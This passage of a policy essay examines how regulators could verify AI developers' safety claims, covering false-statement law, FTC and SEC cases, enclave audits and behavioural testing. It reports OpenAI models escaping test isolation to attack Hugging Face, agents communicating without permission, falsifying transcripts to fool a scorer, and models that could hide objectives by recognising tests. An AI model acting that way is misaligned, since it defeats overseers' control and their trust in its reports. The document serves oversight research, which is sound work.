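| The laboratory tested the model before its release | Access records with later dates |
| It tested the version that the company released | Different digital fingerprints for the two files |
| The developer had not seen the requests | An email in which the laboratory shared them |
| The model refused 496 of them | The laboratory's transcripts |
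| The developer set the limit on 1 February | A later draft with a stricter limit |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code changes too.

The new version omits the judgement that the risk is low, and readers may find it harder to draw that conclusion from the figures. Even if the model had refused all 500 requests, the test would show with 95% confidence only that it would answer fewer than about 0.6% of similar ones. A million such requests could still produce about 6,000 dangerous answers. A determined user would also try wordings that the laboratory had not thought of.

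### Weak tests and sincere beliefs

Suppose a developer asks its model 20 simple questions about pathogens, gets 20 refusals and announces that the model is safe. If its managers believe this, they have not knowingly lied, so they have not broken section 1001. Under SB 53 their belief must also be reasonable. But developers and regulators have not agreed on a minimum test for biological risk. The attorney general would therefore need experts to testify that 20 questions were too few, and the developer could find experts who disagreed.

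American securities law treats sincere opinions similarly. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company does not make a false statement of fact merely because its sincere opinion turns out to be wrong, but it may still mislead investors if it omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. By this reasoning, a developer that disclosed its 20 questions would be safer than one that called its testing "rigorous".

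If an employee had warned managers in writing that the questions were too easy, a prosecutor could use the warning to show that the managers knew, much as the consultant's report showed what MORSECORP knew about its cybersecurity score. A regulator could also prescribe a minimum test, which would make it easy to prove that a developer had skipped it. But the minimum might soon be out of date, and some developers would do no more than it required.

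### False claims about AI products

American regulators have had more success against false claims about what AI products can do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought the first two cases in the table, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought the others.

| Company | What it claimed | Evidence against the claim | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
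| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | The company admitted to SEC examiners that it had not used the data | $225,000 |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders still needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
| accessiBe, 2025 | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | Menus, headings and other basic parts of customers' websites did not meet them | $1 million |
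| Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text | Order to stop and notify customers, no fine |
| DoNotPay, 2025 | Its service could replace a human lawyer | The company had never tested whether it performed as well as one | $193,000 |

All five companies settled, so no court tested the evidence. In April 2025 federal prosecutors also charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

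These claims were easier to disprove than a judgement about catastrophic risk because they described what a product was already doing. An investigator could try the product, count the human workers or ask for the test results. Presto's system took orders every day, and each order that needed human help was evidence against the company. If a developer wrongly says the risk of a catastrophe is low, nothing may ever happen that contradicts the statement.

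The law also made the FTC's task easier, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone and expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. It could therefore act against DoNotPay without measuring how good the service was. If legislators required AI developers to keep evidence for each safety statement from the day they made the statement, an attorney general could penalise a developer that had none, without proving that its model was dangerous.

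### Logs, evaluators, employees and incident reports

A developer's logs can show when a test ran, which version of the model it used and what the model answered. They cannot show that the test was hard enough, and the developer could edit them or leave out a bad result. A copy held by a cloud computing company would be harder for the developer to change.

Logs also cover only the work that the developer chose to record. To find undeclared uses of AI chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating a data centre's total work from measurements such as its power consumption. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of the total, inspectors can ask about the rest. But Baker and colleagues designed this method for states overseeing thousands of chips for months, and much of the technology does not exist yet. The method would probably miss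 a test that a developer ran on a few chips in an afternoon and then suppressed.

Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's measurements and look for dangers it missed, but they cannot vouch for models or documents they have not seen. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says that investigators of an incident must be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

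Outside checks seem to be rare even in published research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample is small and only one person assessed it, but such checks are unlikely to be common if none of the ten papers cited one.

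Employees can report what managers knew when they made a statement, which is often the hardest thing for a prosecutor to prove. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but warn that their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows about a lie has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a lie known to five people has a 23% chance of being reported, and a lie known to 50 has a 92% chance. A suppressed test may involve only a handful of people. Whistleblowers also cannot report a danger that nobody at the company has noticed.

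An incident report can disprove a claim that something has never happened. A lack of reports proves much less, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. A falling number of incidents can also mislead a regulator. In one of deVadoss's simulations, an AI system became less reliable, and the deployer noticed and switched to a backup. Failures fell from about 220 to 41. But if each task the backup handled cost a fifth as much as a failure, the deployer's total losses were higher than if it had kept using the faulty system.

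### Two accounts of one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls that isolated them during a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day (Forlini, 2026).

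If OpenAI had declared on 15 July that its test models were safely contained, the declaration would have been false but apparently sincere, though it might not have been reasonable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

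On 26 August OpenAI published its own 37-page report, and three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, published a 91-page one. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 AI agents that had communicated without permission, of which about 700 joined the attack. From the agents' recorded reasoning, they concluded that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the test was scored. Press reports had commonly described it as an attempt to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

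The outside report confirms only part of OpenAI's account. It deals mostly with 7 to 13 July and leaves out earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. For example, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but that claim was outside the researchers' remit. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

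OpenAI also controlled the researchers' access. They spent six days at the company, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had noted. One reader of the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong still called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted OpenAI to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

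The researchers also found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts to try to fool an automated scorer. A developer's logs can therefore be wrong even if nobody at the company has altered them.

### An audit inside a sealed computer

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. The chip can then sign a record of what it ran, using a secret key that the owner cannot extract. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such enclaves to let an auditor test a model without the developer handing it over or the auditor revealing the questions.

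1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both, which the developer and auditor check before they send anything.
3. The developer sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
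4. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single overall result in a public log, along with the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions. The chip signs the whole entry.
5. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave compares its fingerprint with the one in the log and refuses to run a different model. The customer receives a signed record that links the reply to the audited model and its score.

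A developer therefore cannot invent a score, or pass the audit with one model and secretly give another to customers who check the signatures. But the signatures do not show that the test questions were good. Everyone must also trust the company that made the secure hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. The developer and auditor could repeat the audit on other companies' hardware, but then a flaw in any one system could leak the model or the questions.

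Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Processing 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without one and 12 cents on a graphics chip. They expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the extra cost considerably. They had to compress the model to make it fit. Their scheme can certify that a compressed copy came from a particular uncompressed model, but the two may behave differently.

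Other researchers want chips to sign records of what AI agents do. *KNOX* (2026) specifies what a verifier may conclude from each signature. For example, one signature covers both the policy limiting an agent's actions and the inputs a planner used to derive that policy, so nobody can later swap in a more permissive one unnoticed.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial operation. But the ratings assume a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. A company willing to lie about safety may not volunteer for a sealed audit, so a regulator would probably have to require one.

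### Charging deployers for misdescribing how they use AI

A deployer can also pass an audit by misdescribing how people use its system. deVadoss proposes charging deployers according to the difference between the uses they declare and the uses a regulator later observes.

A hypothetical clinic's chatbot fails on 2% of routine questions and 10% of medical ones. Half of its questions are medical, so it fails 6% of the time, which is above the regulator's limit of 5%. An auditor tests 400 questions, in the proportions the clinic declares, and passes the chatbot if it fails on no more than 11. The clinic can improve its chances of passing by declaring that most questions are routine.

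Under the proposal, the regulator would later look at real questions and score the declaration on each one. The score is twice the square of the share declared for the other type of question. If the clinic declares that 80% of its questions are routine, each routine question scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, and each medical one scores 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. Since half are actually medical, the average is 0.68. An honest declaration averages 0.5, the lowest average the clinic can get.

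The table assumes that a certificate is worth $1 million to the clinic and that the regulator charges $2 million for each point of the average score.

| Declared share of routine questions | Chance of passing | Expected gain from the false figure | Average score | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 0.2% | none | 0.50 | none |
| 55% | 0.5% | about $3,000 | 0.505 | $10,000 |
| 80% | 22% | about $220,000 | 0.68 | $360,000 |
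| 100% | 89% | about $890,000 | 1.00 | $1,000,000 |

None of these false figures is worth declaring. If the regulator charged only $1 million per point, declaring 80% or 100% would pay.

No finite charge makes every deployer perfectly honest. For very small misstatements, the gain rises roughly in proportion to the misstatement while the extra charge rises with its square, so a tiny exaggeration can still be profitable. The regulator can, however, limit how many failures a deployer can hide. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments but did not test any real AI system. With no charge, deployments that failed too often still passed 46% of the time. A charge per point of ten times the certificate's value reduced this to 0.2%, the same as with honest declarations.

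The regulator would not have to prove that the clinic lied, since the charge depends only on the figures. But a clinic would also pay extra if it made an honest forecast and its patients then began to ask different questions. In this example, even a perfectly accurate declaration would cost the clinic $1 million, which is as much as the certificate is worth. A regulator could correct this by refunding what a perfectly accurate declaration would have cost. The regulator would also need to see how people actually used the chatbot, for example through a cloud company's records, and this could expose private medical questions.

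### The limits of behavioural tests

Most of the tests described so far are behavioural, meaning that someone gives a model questions or tasks and records what it does. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests cannot support the strongest safety claims that governments now want.

Seth and Sankarapu's first premise is that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective. This is disputable, since SB 53, for example, does not require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can satisfy the law without giving outsiders a way to verify its claims.

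The second premise is that a behavioural test shows only what a model does under test conditions. The third is that a model with a hidden objective could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Its test record would then match a harmless model's, so a clean record could not show which kind the developer had built.

If every model with a hidden objective concealed it perfectly, a clean record would have a likelihood ratio of 1. If the tests exposed 30% of such models, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. Behavioural tests can therefore still provide evidence, but their value depends on how often they would catch a deceptive model, which nobody knows. Seth and Sankarapu do not object to behavioural tests for simpler claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within a stated limit.

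Some defenders of behavioural testing reply that regulators already accept probabilistic evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand failures in those products much better than anyone understands failures in advanced AI systems. Testing alone would not be enough for aircraft either. Navaie notes that designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from test flights alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe.

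An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by checking cases from real use. In another of deVadoss's proposals, the auditor secretly chooses which real cases to check before they happen, and publishes an encrypted record of the choice so that nobody can change it later. Suppose a system fails 6% of the time in real use, but recognises every ordinary test and fails 60% less often during them. If the audit allows a failure rate of up to 5%, the system would wrongly pass 74% of the time with ordinary tests, but only 0.2% of the time with the secret sample. This method works for frequent failures, but it would not expose a model that behaved well until it had a rare opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

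The best reply is that a developer can claim that its safeguards would contain a model even if it had a hidden objective, instead of claiming that it has none. Outside teams can then test that claim by attacking the safeguards. Such claims need checking, since OpenAI's safeguards failed in July and its staff took a week to find out. But the escape was an event, so records of it could disprove a claim that the models were contained. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this approach is useful, but say it does not show whether the model itself is safe.

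Another proposal is to let verifiers look inside models. A probe is a simple program that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. In one study, probes flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. At the 95% rate, an honest answer is about 20 times as likely as a deceptive one to go unflagged (a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.05). But a probe may miss kinds of deception that its designers never tested, and outside verifiers rarely get the access they need to use one.

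Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which verifiers would try to reproduce a developer's probe results and two other kinds of internal evidence inside an enclave. An independent body would set minimum standards beforehand, and the verifiers would publish the outcome even if the evidence fell short. They concede that the methods are immature and that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. If the trial failed, they would want governments to ask developers for narrower claims rather than accept weak evidence for broad ones.
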